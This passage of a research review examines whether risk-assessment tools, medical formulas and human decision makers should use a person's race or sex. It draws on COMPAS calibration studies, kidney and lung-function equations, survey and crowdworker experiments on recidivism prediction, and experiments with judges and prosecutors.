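Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, plotted reoffending at each COMPAS score in Broward County and found that this tool also appears to be roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica had accused the tool of bias because of its error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label. *Data Governance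 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which gives these figures, concludes that ProPublica and the tool's developer were both right because they were measuring different things. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, according to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). When these rates differ, a calibrated tool cannot also have equal error rates, whether or not it uses race.

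Researchers have also measured how much including race improves a tool's predictions. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) tested four statistical methods on the COMPAS data with and without race. With logistic regression, a standard technique, 33.0% of predictions were wrong without race and 32.8% with it. Adding race lowered the error rate of two other methods by 0.3 percentage points and raised that of the fourth by 1.5. For violent reoffending, it changed no method's error rate by more than 0.4 points. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) also found no substantial gain, and suggested this was because the other inputs already predict a person's race fairly well.

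A risk tool that leaves out race may still use information about it through other inputs. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) trained a model on every input except race, and the model still rated a large share of Black defendants high risk. The paper then adjusted the other inputs to remove information about race, and the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This means that in 100 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the adjusted model would rank about one more pair wrongly. Racial differences in false positive rates shrank, but differences in how often high-risk or low-risk predictions were correct grew somewhat.

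These accuracy figures can't establish that leaving out race is harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants with identical records, the sex-blind tool gives everyone a 47% risk. The best guess is that nobody will reoffend, which is wrong 470 times. A sex-specific tool gives men 50% and women 35%. Predicting that no women will reoffend is wrong 70 times, and any guess about the men is wrong 400 times. Both tools are therefore wrong 470 times, even though the sex-blind tool overstates every woman's risk by 12 points. Calibration is the better test because it would reveal that error. On the evidence from the PCRA and COMPAS, leaving out race distorts scores much less than leaving out sex, if rearrest is a fair measure of reoffending.

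### When rearrest is the wrong measure

That condition matters because arrest data don't show how much of a gap between groups comes from uneven policing. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalysed COMPAS and a Pennsylvania tool with a parameter for how biased the arrest data might be. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences, where the police go looking for crime. It also found that the likelihood of arrest varied with the offender's race even for violent offences.

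Uneven policing can make adding an input to a risk tool harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show this for neighbourhood. Suppose people in two districts each commit six offences, on average, over some period. Police make an arrest for half the offences in district A and a quarter of those in district B. Two men, one from each district, both have two past arrests. The man from A has probably committed about four offences and the man from B about eight.

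Now suppose that each man's future offending will fall halfway between his own past and the average of six. The man from A will commit about five more offences and the man from B about seven, but the police will arrest the man from A 2.5 times on average and the man from B only 1.75 times. A tool that predicts arrests will therefore wrongly rank the man from A as the greater risk if it includes the district. Without the district, it will give them equal scores, which is closer to the truth.

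Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that developers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is positively correlated with the measured outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that input. They tested the idea on 25,918 people whom police in a large US county had arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. Because no one could observe who really offended again, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that neighbourhood had little effect on offending, the model without neighbourhood predicted the simulated offending better.

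The same rule would apply to race, but developers would have to know how race relates to true offending, and they have only arrests.

### The case for including race

Kleinberg and colleagues argue for including race when the inputs are biased, as with teachers' recommendation letters. For arrests, they imagine a city where Black and white residents commit crimes equally often, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. A risk tool predicts missed court dates, which they assume are recorded accurately. If each genuine arrest adds 10 points to a base risk of 10%, a white defendant with two arrests has a risk of 30%, and a Black defendant with two arrests, one of them false, has a risk of 20%. A blind tool trained on equal numbers of Black and white defendants gives each of them 25%, which is too high for the Black defendant and too low for the white one. A tool that includes race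 would give less weight to a Black defendant's arrests and get both risks right.

They also simulated college admissions using a national survey that followed American teenagers from 1988, with 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone on to a four-year college. They set each algorithm so that 14% of the students it admitted had a college grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by a race-blind algorithm, 11% when the high-school data were first adjusted so that both races had the same averages, and 19% with a race-aware algorithm. Test scores and other high-school measures predicted college grades differently for the two groups, so the blind algorithm rejected some Black students who went on to do well. With only 469 Black students, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

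These corrections depend on an accurate measure of the outcome. The case for including race is therefore stronger for a score that predicts missed court dates, which courts record themselves, than for one that predicts rearrest.

The same difficulty affects estimates of the losses caused by fairness requirements. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), used data on 3,377 Broward defendants to compare a rule that aims only at public safety with rules that must also satisfy common definitions of fairness. Each fairness requirement led to more violent crime by released defendants and to the detention of some low-risk people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), reply that such losses are measured against biased rearrest data, so a fairness constraint that seems to introduce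 an error may correct one. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the estimated losses, but it doesn't show that there are none. They also point out that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, and without such data no one can confirm that the constrained tool predicts crime better.

### Race in medical formulas

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check a formula against a direct measurement of what it estimates. Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, and laboratories use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. Until 2021, many American laboratories also used race. The standard 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying research had faster measured filtration, on average, than others with the same creatinine level. In 2021 a task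 force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that omits race but still includes sex.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula estimates kidney function at 21.5 if he is Black and 18.6 if he is not, while the 2021 formula gives 19.7 either way. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate is 20 or below. With this blood test, a white man qualified under the old formula and a Black man did not, but both qualify under the new one. At a creatinine level of 3.5, though, a white man's estimate rises from 19.2 to 20.4 with the 2021 formula, so he no longer qualifies.

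From January 2023, transplant centres also had to look for Black patients whom the old formula had kept off the waiting list and credit them with the time they had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed the new formula, compared it with direct measurements in 4,050 people. The old formula overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Deleting the multiplier from the old formula led to an underestimate of 7.1 in Black participants. The new formula underestimated filtration by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. Removing race therefore changed the direction of the error for Black participants and increased the error for others. A formula that also used cystatin C, a second substance in the blood,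 was more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral or a transplant. Underestimating it can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or to turn down a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney. Removing race therefore helped Black patients who needed a transplant, but may have made some other treatments harder to get.

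*Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated what would happen if American doctors stopped adjusting breathing tests for race. The race-neutral equations predicted respiratory illness about as well as the race-adjusted ones. But more Black patients would be classified as having impaired lungs, which would increase disability payments to Black veterans and make some Black workers ineligible for physically demanding jobs.

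### What the public thinks

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2016) asked 100 online workers which facts a pretrial risk tool could fairly use, and 21% accepted race and 26% accepted gender. When asked to suppose that the attribute made predictions more accurate, 42% of the same workers accepted race and 55% accepted gender. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) reports these results along with a larger, randomised study of the same question.

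In a July 2020 survey, 1,009 American adults, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity, chose between two pretrial tools. Half compared a race-blind tool with one that used race, and the other half compared a gender-blind tool with one that used gender. Among those given no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 65% preferred the gender-blind one.

Another group first read a short summary of an argument against blinding. According to the race version, three past arrests are a weaker sign of danger for a Black man than for a white man, so a race-blind tool overestimates the Black man's risk. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3, this group's average was close to 0. The shift was clear for race but barely statistically significant for gender (p = 0.048). Surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers found similar shifts.

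A third group was told that the blind tool would release 50% of both Black and white defendants, and that the race-specific tool would release between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, depending on the version. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the share of Black defendants it would release. People who had no information gave almost the same answers as those who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants, so Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people assume this from the start. Many respondents called the use of race immoral, but even those who said that classifying people by race was wrong in itself moved towards the race-specific tool after reading the summary.

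The survey shows that opinions can change, but it isn't a good guide to where they would settle. Only about 60 people answered each version of the question without further information. The summary was also one-sided, because respondents learned that biased arrests distort the inputs, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, but not that they can distort the outcome as well. To keep the task simple, the researchers left out how either tool would affect crime rates.

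Nyarko and colleagues propose that agencies build both a blind and a group-aware tool, and adopt the group-aware one only if it benefits the protected group. In Broward County this rule would probably favour a sex-specific tool, since women's scores there overstate their risk. The rule would be harder to apply to race. An agency could count how many Black defendants each tool would lead judges to detain, but it would need a better measure of crime than rearrest to know which tool estimated their risk more accurately.

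## Online experiments: laypeople predicting reoffending with and without the defendant's race

To find out how people use a defendant's race, researchers need an experiment in which only some participants see it, because validation studies cannot show this. The best-known such experiment appears in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College. It mainly tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people, but Dressel and Farid ran it twice, once without the defendants' race and once with it.

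### The Broward records and the 2018 experiment

The cases came from the Broward County file that ProPublica had used, which covers 7,214 pretrial defendants from 2013 and 2014. It lists their age, sex, race, charges, criminal history and COMPAS scores, and any new arrest within two years. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, reused this sample and counted 530 Black defendants, 377 white defendants and 93 of other races. Only 197 were women. Within two years, 57% of the Black defendants and 37% of the white defendants were arrested again.

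Dressel and Farid hired 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. Each worker judged 50 defendants, and 20 workers judged each defendant. For each case, workers read a short paragraph giving the defendant's sex, age, charge, number of adult convictions and juvenile record, with a description of the alleged crime. They then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" After each answer, the screen showed whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. Workers were paid $1, plus a $5 bonus for reaching 65% accuracy. A second group of 400 judged the same defendants from the same descriptions, but with race added to the opening sentence, which might now describe a Black male aged 31 instead of a male aged 31.

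Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reports that the majority vote of the 20 workers was correct for 67.0% of defendants when the workers were not shown race and 66.5% when they were. COMPAS was correct for 65.2%. Individual workers averaged 62%, with a range of 38% to 80%.

The workers' errors differed by race even when they did not know the defendant's race. Mallari and colleagues recalculated the rates from individual answers in the version without race. The false positive rate was 46.7% for Black defendants and 31.1% for white defendants. The false negative rate was 31.1% for Black defendants and 42.7% for white ones. With race shown, the errors leaned the same way, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

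Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, compared workers' pooled answers with and without the defendant's race. By their figures, the false positive rates were 45% for Black and 25% for white defendants without race, and 41% and 32% with it. The false negative rates were 26% and 50% without race, and 30% and 41% with it. So the gaps seem to have narrowed when workers knew the defendant's race. But the sample has only about 140 white defendants who reoffended, so the fall from 50% to 41% reflects a change in the pooled prediction for only about a dozen people. The figures also depend on counting a ten-to-ten split among the workers as a prediction of reoffending. Mallari and colleagues' larger experiment found no such narrowing when they added the defendant's race.

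### Why similar accuracy does not mean that people ignored race

Dressel and Farid concluded that including race had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. The experiment can't establish that the workers ignored race.

The case descriptions included details correlated with race even when they didn't state it. When Tan and colleagues built statistical models of the workers' answers, the number of past convictions mattered most, followed by age. Dressel points out in Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018) that Black Americans are more likely to have past convictions on record. Anyone who relies on convictions will therefore predict reoffending more often for Black defendants, and can produce the gap in error rates without being told a defendant's race.

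Accuracy is also a poor test for bias when about half of the defendants reoffend. Suppose the race label led the crowd to switch its prediction from no to yes for 50 Black defendants, 25 of whom reoffended. The crowd would gain 25 right answers and lose 25, so its accuracy would not change. But the false positive rate for Black defendants would rise by 11 percentage points, because only about 228 of those in the sample did not reoffend.

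The race label may also affect only some cases. Tan and colleagues found that defendants had 7.9 past convictions on average when both COMPAS and the workers correctly rated them high risk, and 0.34 when both correctly rated them low risk. A race label is unlikely to change anyone's mind about defendants in either group. If a third of cases were in doubt and the label shifted answers by 6 points only in those cases, the average shift over all cases would be 2 points.

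Tan and colleagues did find a small shift. They turned the 20 answers for each defendant into a ten-point score. With race shown, white defendants scored about 0.16 points lower, and Black defendants and those of other races about 0.14 points higher. These shifts are equivalent to roughly one or two workers in every hundred changing their answer. Because different workers saw each version, a slightly harsher group of recruits could account for some of the difference.

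Bansak also tested whether the crowd's estimates of risk matched how often defendants reoffended, which accuracy does not measure. If 18 of 20 workers predicted a new crime, for example, the crowd's estimate was in effect 90%. The crowd was overconfident, with too many near-unanimous votes, and its estimates matched actual reoffending less well than those of simple statistical models. The match seemed even worse when workers saw the defendant's race, but that difference may be due to chance.

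### Making race harder to miss

Mallari and colleagues doubted that race has no effect on people's predictions. One word in a block of text is easy to overlook, so they varied how strongly the defendant's race drew attention (its salience). They first repeated Dressel and Farid's version without race and got almost the same results, with an average accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 62.3% in the original.

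The researchers then recruited 1,600 new workers, half of them women, and assigned 400 to each of four conditions. One group was not told the defendant's race, one read it in the text, one saw a photo, and one got both the text label and the photo. ProPublica's file has no photos, so the researchers matched each defendant to a face of the same race and sex and a similar age from the Chicago Face Database, a collection psychologists built for research. They blurred the pictures slightly to make them look less professional, and told the workers only afterwards that the faces were not the defendants'. They also stopped giving feedback after each answer.

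| | No race | Label | Photo | Label and photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers predicting reoffending** | | | | |
| All workers | 54.7% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 53.1% |
| Men | 52.4% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| Women | 56.6% | 57.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Women, about Black defendants | 63.3% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| Women, about white defendants | 49.3% | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| **Errors by all workers** | | | | |
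| False positive rate, Black defendants | 48.6% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 44.7% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 37.8% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 28.3% | 27.5% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 37.4% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

As in 2018, the race label alone changed workers' predictions very little. The photo alone also had almost no effect. When workers saw both, they predicted reoffending slightly less often, and the drop came from women's predictions about Black defendants. The researchers had expected race to make workers harsher towards Black defendants. They suggest that the photos may have made the defendants seem more human, and that the label was needed because race can be hard to infer from a face.

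Accuracy for Black defendants barely changed (63.1% with no race and 63.7% with both), but workers wrongly predicted a new crime for fewer Black defendants and missed more of those who did reoffend. The gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates fell from 10.8 points to 6.5.

These differences are less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The reported test statistic for the four conditions is close to the value you get by treating all 80,000 answers as independent, but each worker gave 50 of them, and some workers are harsher than others. If the share of yes answers varied between workers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of two groups of 400 workers would typically differ by about a point because of who happened to be in each group, and a drop of 1.6 points would not be remarkable. The 4-point drop among women judging Black defendants is harder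 to attribute to chance, but the researchers found it only after splitting the answers by the worker's sex and the defendant's race.

Women's answers changed significantly and men's did not, but the paper includes no test of whether the two changes differ, so the figures don't show that men and women react differently to race. Women also started from a higher level, and their average with both the label and the photo was still above the men's.

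### The same record with a different race

In the first experiment, the Black and white defendants had different records, which might have influenced the effect. In the second experiment, Mallari and colleagues changed only the defendant's race. Another 1,600 workers each judged 20 defendants three times, once with a label and photo presenting the defendant as Black, once as white, and once with no race given and a box reading "Image Unavailable". The 60 cases appeared without a break so that they looked like 60 different people. Half of the defendants were women this time.

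| Answers predicting reoffending | No race | Shown as white | Shown as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 53.4% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Men | 52.2% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Women | 54.8% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Women, about male defendants | 60.8% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Women, about female defendants | 48.7% | 51.0% | 49.0% |

This experiment tests the effect of race better than the first because every worker judged all three versions, so a generally harsh worker was harsh in each. Workers were 1 point less likely to predict reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same record. Again, only female workers' answers differed significantly by the defendant's race. The difference was significant when they judged women but not when they judged men.

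A difference of 1 point means that one answer in a hundred depended on the defendant's apparent race. The workers' inconsistency was much greater, since on average their answers about the same defendant agreed only 75% of the time.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of hiding race. In the first, workers who were not shown the defendant's race predicted reoffending more often than those who saw the label and photo. In the second, workers predicted it least often when race was missing. Mallari and colleagues think that the photos in neighbouring cases may have made workers more considerate throughout, or that the "Image Unavailable" box may have changed how they saw the defendant. Anyone who designs a blinded form faces the same problem, because readers may react to a visible gap where a photo or name should be.

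Mallari and colleagues suspect that some workers overcompensated for fear of being biased. Something similar happened in the lie-detection experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *White People Show Race Bias When Judging Deception*. White participants who watched videos of students were more likely to believe the Black students than the white ones, apparently mainly because they wanted to avoid being prejudiced. If the workers did the same, their answers may show how they want to treat Black defendants when race is obvious, and they might judge differently when they are not thinking about race.

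### Black and white participants

About three-quarters of the workers in Mallari and colleagues' first experiment were white and 7% were Black, so the results mostly reflect white people's judgements. Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, recruited equal numbers of Black and white respondents for a survey that also used the Broward cases. Each respondent saw a set of defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended, and received no feedback. Both groups tended to favour defendants of their own race, but the effect was small.

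Even a small preference for defendants of one's own race can matter if most participants belong to one group. If everyone predicted reoffending 2 percentage points less often for defendants of their own race, equal numbers of Black and white participants would lower the rate of such predictions by 1 point for both Black and white defendants. With the mix of workers in Mallari and colleagues' first experiment, the rate would fall by 1.5 points for white defendants and about 0.1 for Black defendants. That difference would be larger than the effect of race in their second experiment, and in the opposite direction. So if the mostly white workers had such a preference, something else must have outweighed it. The staff of a courthouse or a prosecutor's office may be just as unbalanced.

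Biswas and colleagues also found that their respondents were less accurate than those in earlier surveys but had much more equal error rates across races. They attribute this to the balanced sets and the lack of feedback. The lack of feedback is a doubtful explanation, because Mallari and colleagues found a slightly larger racial gap in false positive rates in their experiment without feedback (10.8 points) than in their replication with feedback (9.2). Balance is also a puzzling explanation, because a Black defendant who did not reoffend has the same record whatever other cases are in the set. Balance could matter only if people judge each case against the others they have just read.

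A more mundane possibility is that less accurate predictions are often more equal across races. Someone who tosses a coin for every defendant has a false positive rate of 50% for both races.

### Feedback and longer case descriptions

Dressel and Farid's design gave the workers advantages that judges lack. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue that the feedback trained the workers and that almost every fact in the paragraph was a known predictor of reoffending. They add that the task's title, "Predicting Crime", may have attracted people interested in the subject, and that the researchers didn't ask about the workers' backgrounds. Several of these critics work for the federal courts' administrative office, which runs its own risk tool, the PCRA, but their points about the design can be tested.

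Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested two of them. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 workers and randomly decided who received feedback. They did not vary race. Feedback made little difference on the original Broward task, where 48% of defendants reoffended. Workers were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

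Feedback improved accuracy far more when the outcome was rare. Only 11% of the same defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so always answering no would be right 89% of the time, and COMPAS did equally well. Workers without feedback were right 60% of the time. At least 29 of their 40 errors per 100 answers were false alarms, since only about 11 of every 100 defendants were arrested for a violent crime. With feedback, workers reached 83% accuracy by their last ten cases.

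Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told all of the workers how rare violent rearrest was, but the workers still overestimated it. Seeing the outcomes one by one largely corrected this. The result is in tension with Gillis and colleagues' theory, in which an officer corrects a mistaken belief after receiving a figure from a tool. It suggests that a printed rate for men and women, or for Black and white defendants, might change people's beliefs less than the theory predicts. Judges seldom get to see individual outcomes, because they may never hear what became of the people they released.

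The researchers also tested longer descriptions, using two sets of records from a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. Some workers saw only age, sex and past arrests, while others read about ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The extra detail hardly improved the workers' predictions but did improve a statistical model's ranking. In one set, 9% of the people on probation went back to prison or jail. Workers with the long descriptions placed 58% of those people in the riskier half of their ratings, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The tool placed 74% of them in its riskier half, and the model 80%.

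This matters for blinding because real files are long and contain much that is irrelevant to risk. Holsinger and colleagues list residence, family structure, victims' statements and finances among the things real decision makers have to read. Dressel and Farid's workers had an unusually clean file, in which deleting one word removed the only explicit mention of race and left few other clues to it apart from the criminal record. Someone reading a full file might infer the defendant's race from the address and other details without predicting any better.

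### How much online workers can tell us about courts

Mallari and colleagues expected their first task to take about ten minutes, which allows 12 seconds for each defendant. The workers' answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Their bonus depended only on accuracy, so they lost as much by wrongly predicting a crime as by failing to predict one, whereas a judge may well think one of these errors far worse than the other.

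This difference matters because race can affect a decision without affecting a prediction. Suppose a judge believes that a Black defendant and a white defendant each have a 40% chance of reoffending. If she detains Black defendants above 35% and white defendants above 45%, she will jail the Black defendant and release the white one. Dressel and Farid's question would not reveal this bias, because her predictions for the two are the same. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) acknowledges that participants in such studies only make predictions, but defends the studies as a way to learn general patterns in how people use information. That seems right for the effects of feedback or rare outcomes, but it is harder to accept for race, where the motive to appear fair, or to be severe, may depend on what is at stake.

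The workers may also have guessed that the study was about race. This would have been easy in Mallari and colleagues' second experiment, where each worker saw 40 faces, half of them Black and half white, mixed with 20 cases marked as having no image. The first experiment showed each worker only one way of presenting the cases, which made the purpose less obvious, but its comparison between groups is statistically weaker.

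Inattention is another weakness, and it tends to hide effects. Mallari and colleagues excluded 236 people from the first experiment and 635 from the second, more than a quarter of those who finished the second, because they failed simple questions placed among the cases, such as whether California has a nickname. People who passed may still have skimmed, and skimmers are likely to notice the number of past convictions but miss a word about race, which a judge would see when the defendant spoke in court.

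The measure of accuracy is also doubtful, because recorded reoffending depends on whom the police catch. Feedback after each answer would have taught the workers to predict arrests, and rewarded them for repeating any bias in policing. Mallari and colleagues' comparison of identical records mostly avoids this problem, because it measures only whether people gave different answers about the same defendant.

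When people predicted reoffending from short criminal histories, most of the racial difference in their errors remained when they weren't told the defendant's race. Whether race affects trained people more is a separate question. Portela, Castillo and colleagues found that professionals predicted reoffending better than other participants, but better predictions are not necessarily less biased.

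## Experiments with judges, prosecutors and mock jurors

Judges, unlike online workers, have a professional duty to be impartial. This might make them less biased than the public, or just as biased but quicker to correct themselves when they notice that race could matter. Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, argue that judges share the public's biases and can correct for them. Their evidence comes from three invented cases, two that hinted at race and one that stated it.

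### The judges and the association test

The researchers recruited 133 trial judges at three judicial education conferences. Seventy came from a large city in the eastern United States, 45 from a large western city and 18 from towns and cities across one state. The judges did not know the subject of the session in advance, so the study did not attract only people interested in race. Eighty-five judges were white, 33 Black, 11 Latino and 4 Asian. The researchers grouped the Latino judges with the Black judges and the Asian judges with the white judges, so about a quarter of the "Black judges" in the results below were Latino.

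After deciding the cases, the judges took the Implicit Association Test, a sorting task on a computer. In one round, they pressed a left-hand key for a white face or a pleasant word and a right-hand key for a Black face or an unpleasant word. In the next round, white faces shared a key with unpleasant words, and Black faces with pleasant words. Psychologists say that someone who sorts faster in the first round has a "white preference", because that person seems to associate white faces with pleasant words more easily.

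Of the 85 white judges, 74 showed a white preference. On average, the white judges were 216 milliseconds faster in the first round than in the second. The Black judges were only 26 milliseconds faster, with wide variation. White volunteers who had taken the test online averaged 158 milliseconds, but the gap between them and the white judges doesn't show that judges are more biased than the public. The judges sorted more slowly in both rounds, which inflates the score, and they all took the rounds in the same order.

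The test measures how quickly people respond, and its scores are only modestly correlated with behaviour. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a review in which scores had a correlation of 0.24 with behaviour in interactions between Black and white people, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in that behaviour. Some psychologists deny that the test measures prejudice at all.

### Two cases that hinted at race

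Before reading the first two cases, the judges did what looked like a test of spatial recognition. A word flashed in one corner of the screen, then random letters covered it, and the judge pressed a key to show which side it was on. The words appeared too briefly for most people to read. Half of the judges got words associated with Black Americans, such as "Harlem", "dreadlocks" and "reggae", and the rest got words with no common theme, such as "sunset" and "toothache".

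The judges then read about William, a 13-year-old who had shoplifted toys, and Michael, a 16-year-old who had robbed a convenience store with a gun. Neither file gave the boy's race. For each boy, the judges chose one of seven outcomes, from a warning (1) to a transfer to adult court (7), and estimated how likely he was to offend again.

The hidden words made no difference on average. The average outcome for the shoplifter was 2.34 after the words associated with Black Americans and 2.40 after the other words. For the robber, it was 4.92 and 4.97. An earlier study by Graham and Lowery had found that police and parole officers judged young offenders more harshly after the same kind of words.

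Rachlinski and colleagues were more interested in whether the effect depended on a judge's test score. Judges with a white preference chose somewhat harsher outcomes after the words associated with Black Americans, and judges with a Black preference chose milder ones. This pattern is the main evidence that unconscious bias affects judges' decisions, but it is weak. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.06, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in 15. The evidence from the judges' estimates of reoffending was weaker still. Because of a programming error, the eastern judges, who made up more than half of the sample, saw each word for 64 milliseconds instead of the intended 153. The task may have brought Black Americans to mind, but unknowingly seeing the word "reggae" did not tell a judge that William was Black, as a clue in a case file might.

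### A case that stated race

The third case was a trial without a jury. A high-school basketball player had injured a teammate and claimed, not very plausibly, self-defence. Some judges read that the defendant was African American and the victim Caucasian, and the others read the reverse. The case came from an earlier study of white mock jurors, people who read or watch a summary of a trial and give a verdict as if they were on the jury.

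| Votes to convict | Black defendant, white victim | White defendant, Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| White judges | 33 of 45 (73%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |
| Black judges | 9 of 18 (50%) | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| White mock jurors in the earlier study | 90% | 70% |

The white judges treated the two defendants about equally. With so few judges, the true difference could be anywhere from about 24 points in the Black defendant's favour to about 11 points against him. This rules out a bias as large as the mock jurors' 20 points, but not one of about 11 points, which would still matter a great deal to a defendant.

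The Black judges were much more willing to acquit the Black defendant than the white one, and the difference between them and the white judges was statistically significant. The gap was widest among Black judges who showed a Black preference on the association test. All 14 who read about the white defendant voted to convict, compared with 4 of the 10 who read about the Black defendant. Among Black judges with a white preference, 10 of 12 voted to convict the white defendant and 5 of 8 voted to convict the Black defendant. These groups are very small. The victim's race also changed whenever the defendant's did, so the judges may have been reacting to either.

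No judge read a version that left out race, so the experiment can't show what blinding would have changed, or whether the Black judges were lenient to one defendant, severe to the other, or both.

### Do judges correct themselves?

Rachlinski and colleagues infer that the white judges noticed race in the third case and took care not to be influenced by it. Most of those judges showed a white preference on the test, which seemed to affect their sentences when the file only hinted at race but did not predict their verdicts when it stated race. When one of the researchers later asked for a show of hands, most of the judges said they had suspected the study was about race. The researchers suggest that Black judges also wanted to avoid appearing biased, but worried less about seeming to favour a Black defendant.

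Rachlinski and colleagues describe another experiment in which doctors behaved similarly. Doctors with a stronger white preference were generally more likely to offer the right treatment to white patients than to Black ones. But among the 67 doctors who had some idea of the study's purpose, those with a stronger white preference were more likely to recommend the treatment for Black patients.

The inference about judges has two weaknesses. The show of hands came during the presentation after the exercises, when the judges had already spent several minutes sorting Black and white faces. That would have revealed the subject to anyone, so the show of hands is weak evidence of what the judges suspected while reading the battery case. The cases also differed in more than how openly they mentioned race. Judges chose a sentence in two cases and a verdict in the other, and the researchers did not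 test whether the effect of a judge's preference differed between the cases. The white judges may have had no bias to correct in the battery case.

Judges can correct for their own bias only if they notice the need to. At a different conference, the researchers asked 36 administrative law judges to compare their ability to avoid racial bias with that of the others in the room, and 35 put themselves in the better half. People that confident have little reason to check their own decisions. Correction may also come too late. Levinson argues in *Forgotten Racial Equality* that judges and jurors may unintentionally misremember the facts of a case in racially biased ways. A judge who treats the facts fairly as she remembers them can then still reach a biased verdict.

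### Prosecutors who read the same police report

In *Race and Class* (2019), Robertson, Baughman and Wright asked 467 American prosecutors how they would handle the case of a man called Johnson, and one version of the case didn't mention his race. Police had arrested Johnson at a train station, where he was slightly drunk and upset about a break-up. He had begged for his fare, shouted obscenities, banged on the turnstiles with the base of a knife and grabbed a woman's arm, but nobody was hurt. The researchers explain in Inquest's *Cracking the Black Box* that they deliberately left room for discretion by choosing facts that could support a misdemeanour or a felony.

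Four versions of the report described Johnson as either Black or white and as either an accountant or a fast-food worker. The fifth gave neither his race nor his job. Robertson and colleagues found no detectable effect of race or class on felony charges, on whether prosecutors sought a fine or jail, or on the size of the fine or length of the jail term. They conclude that something other than prosecutors' prejudice accounts for the known disparities in criminal justice.

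The study could have missed quite large effects. *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions* (Wright, Cain and Baughman, 2024) reports that, of the 542 prosecutors who completed the same survey, 16% would charge a felony, 28% would seek jail and 42% would seek a fine. If the 467 prosecutors in the race analysis were spread evenly over the five versions, about 187 read about a Black man, 187 about a white man and 93 about a man of unstated race. The table shows how large a true gap would have to be for a study of this size to detect it four times in five at the usual 5% significance level.

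| Decision | Share of all prosecutors | Black versus white suspect | Black suspect versus race left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a felony | 16% | 11 points | 13 points |
| Seek jail | 28% | 13 points | 16 points |
| Seek a fine | 42% | 14 points | 18 points |

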